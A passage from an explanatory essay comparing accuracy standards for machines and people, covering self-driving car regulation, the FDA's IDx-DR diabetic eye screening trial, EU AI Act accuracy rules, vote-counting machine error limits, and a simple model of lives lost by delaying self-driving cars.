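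The UN regulation on approving such cars is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026 the UN gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026).

In May, the UK proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply the competent and careful standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) shows that the proposal would let manufacturers use either a model of a reference driver or a list of behaviors. Two companies could then meet the same rule by comparing their cars with different reference drivers, and regulators would have to decide whether both drivers were good enough.

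### Goals fixed before the trial

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

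The company's trial had preset goals of 85 percent sensitivity and 82.5 percent specificity. The reference standard was a specialist reading center's assessment of more detailed images. These results are for the 819 patients whose photographs the software could read.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software referred the patient | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software cleared the patient | 25 | 556 | 581 |
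| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

The software caught 87.4 percent of patients with the disease and cleared 89.5 percent of those without it, so it met both goals. But the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 82 to 91 percent, so its true sensitivity could be below the 85 percent goal. These figures exclude the roughly 4 percent of patients whose photographs the software couldn't read. About 4 percent of the patients it cleared had the disease.

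A test that misses one in eight cases of a disease that can blind people could still find more cases than eye doctors do. The FDA said at the time that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor each year. If eye doctors never missed a case but saw only half the patients, they would find 50 of every 100 cases. A test in the office that patients already visit would find about 87 if everyone took it. Eye doctors also miss cases. In their 2018 paper on the trial, the company's founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, and his colleagues cited earlier studies in which ophthalmologists caught between a third and three quarters of cases.

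Later products have had an easier route. Most AI devices reach the US market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, as two more autonomous tests for the same eye disease, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, did in 2020 and 2022. This saves time, but standards could slip if each product only has to come close to the one before. If each were 2 percentage points less sensitive than its predecessor, the fifth would catch about 79 percent of cases, well below the original goal. The FDA can guard against this because it requires clinical test results for products of this type.

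The agency can also approve a plan for future changes, which lets a manufacturer update its software within agreed limits without applying again. This is a practical answer to Koopman's worry that evidence about an old version is of little use in judging the new one, provided the plan's tests are strict enough to catch a bad update.

### "Appropriate" accuracy

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets no numerical accuracy threshold. Its rules are strictest for "high-risk" systems, which include software used in hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. Under the main accuracy rule, *Article 15*, published by the European Commission, these systems must "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lives. *Recital 74* in the law's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the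 "generally acknowledged state of the art".

Comparing a product with the state of the art can give a different answer from comparing it with people. If people are right 90 percent of the time and the best software 99 percent, a product that is right 95 percent of the time beats people but may fall short of the legal standard. If the best software is right 80 percent of the time and people 95 percent, a product that is right 80 percent of the time matches the state of the art, and a regulator who wanted higher accuracy would have to argue that the product's purpose requires it.

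Article 15 also requires suppliers to declare their systems' accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. That would help buyers, but a declared figure of 95 percent still depends on the base rate and the choice of test cases. The article doesn't require a human baseline, so a bank could learn how often a credit-scoring system is wrong without learning whether its own staff do better.

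Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. If a product follows a standard that the EU has officially recognized, the law presumes it complies. The European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) says Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of these standards, on quality management, in October 2026.

The standard on accuracy will take longer. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body, gives its start date as 4 August 2026. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard will contain requirements and guidance for AI systems in general, not for any specific sector. It can therefore set out how suppliers should measure and report accuracy, but it is unlikely to specify how many fractures an AI system that reads scans may miss.

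The EU has postponed the duty, partly because the standards were late. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules apply to AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2028.

### One error in 500,000

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 adopted a target for US vote-counting machines of no more than one error in 10 million ballot positions, where a position is any spot that a voter could mark. The highest error rate allowed in testing is one in 500,000. A machine has to read about 1.5 million positions without a mistake to show with 95 percent confidence that it meets the testing limit.

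People who count ballots by hand are far less accurate than this. In a 2012 Rice University study, Goggin, Byrne and Gilbert found that hand counts had error rates of up to 2 percent, depending on the method. In a 2018 study, Ansolabehere and colleagues compared original counts with recounts in two Wisconsin elections and reported that scanners were more accurate on average than hand counting.

In a contest with four candidates, each vote involves four positions, so an error rate of one in 500,000 positions is one in 125,000 votes. A hand count that got 0.5 percent of votes wrong would make about 600 times as many errors as a machine at that limit.

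There are good reasons for this double standard. A scanner can easily detect a filled-in oval, so near-perfect accuracy is easy to achieve. Elections can also be close, and a machine's errors may all favor the same candidate. Suppose a count of a million votes in a two-candidate race gives 5,000 votes to the wrong candidate. If the errors go either way at random, they will typically change the margin by about 140 votes, but if a fault sends them all the same way, they will change it by 10,000.

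The limit covers only the machine's own counting, not unclear marks or mistakes by the people who set it up. In 2020 Antrim County, Michigan, first reported that Joe Biden was ahead when Donald Trump had won there, because officials hadn't updated all of their equipment after a ballot change. A hand count of the paper ballots later closely matched the corrected machine total. Hand counting is less accurate than scanning, but it is a useful check because people are unlikely to make the same mistakes as a scanner.

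### The case for a stricter standard

An error rate already includes every repeat of a fault, so repetition is an extra reason for a stricter standard only when the harm depends on the total, as in an election vote count, or when simultaneous failures overwhelm the backup, as in the San Francisco blackout.

Even then, a lower average error rate may not be the best protection, because a machine that almost never fails can still fail everywhere on the same day. Introducing it gradually, keeping a backup and being able to withdraw it quickly would limit the damage more directly. Article 15 suggests backup plans for this reason, while the UN rules rely on continuous monitoring.

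Another argument for requiring greater accuracy from machines is that it may be unclear who is responsible for their errors. The House of Commons Transport Committee says liability for self-driving cars becomes more complex because the owner and operator share it. But a lower error rate would only reduce the number of disputes, not settle who is responsible, which the law can do. The Law Commissions proposed removing criminal responsibility from the person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself. Under the draft British principles, a regulated company must make sure the car follows them.

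### What waiting costs

The reply to all these arguments is that people keep making mistakes while approval is pending. In RAND's 2017 analysis, Kalra and Groves compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They ran the comparison under hundreds of assumptions about how quickly the cars would improve and how many people would use them. Over the long run, waiting never saved lives, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

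A much simpler model shows why. Suppose human drivers kill 36,000 people a year. Self-driving cars start out 10 percent safer and improve by 8 percentage points a year until they are 90 percent safer. Once they are legal, their share of all driving rises by 4 percentage points a year.

| Policy | Lives saved over 30 years |
|---|---|
| Allow the cars now | 564,000 |
| Wait 10 years, until they are 90% safer | 272,000 |
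| Allow them now, but a scandal after 3 years leads to a 15-year ban | 104,000 |

Allowing self-driving cars now saves 292,000 more lives than waiting, but only 52,000 of those are in the first ten years. The rest are saved later, because the cars are already in wide use when they become very safe. If the cars also need experience on public roads to improve, waiting leads to even more deaths.

In the last row, early crashes turn the public against the cars and lead to a long ban, so starting early saves fewer lives than waiting. Assuming that waiting carries no such risk, allowing the cars now is still the better policy in this model unless the chance of such a ban is above about 63 percent. The risk of a backlash is therefore a much weaker objection than it might seem, but it gives regulators a reason to keep early mistakes rare and visible.

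The model also assumes that people will use the cars as soon as they are legal. The survey by Shariff and colleagues suggests that few Americans would ride in one only slightly safer than the average driver. If almost nobody used the early cars, allowing them would save few more lives than waiting would. The British standard may be a reasonable compromise. If careful drivers crash a third less often than average, as in the example above, the standard is stricter than RAND's 10 percent but much easier to reach than 75 percent.
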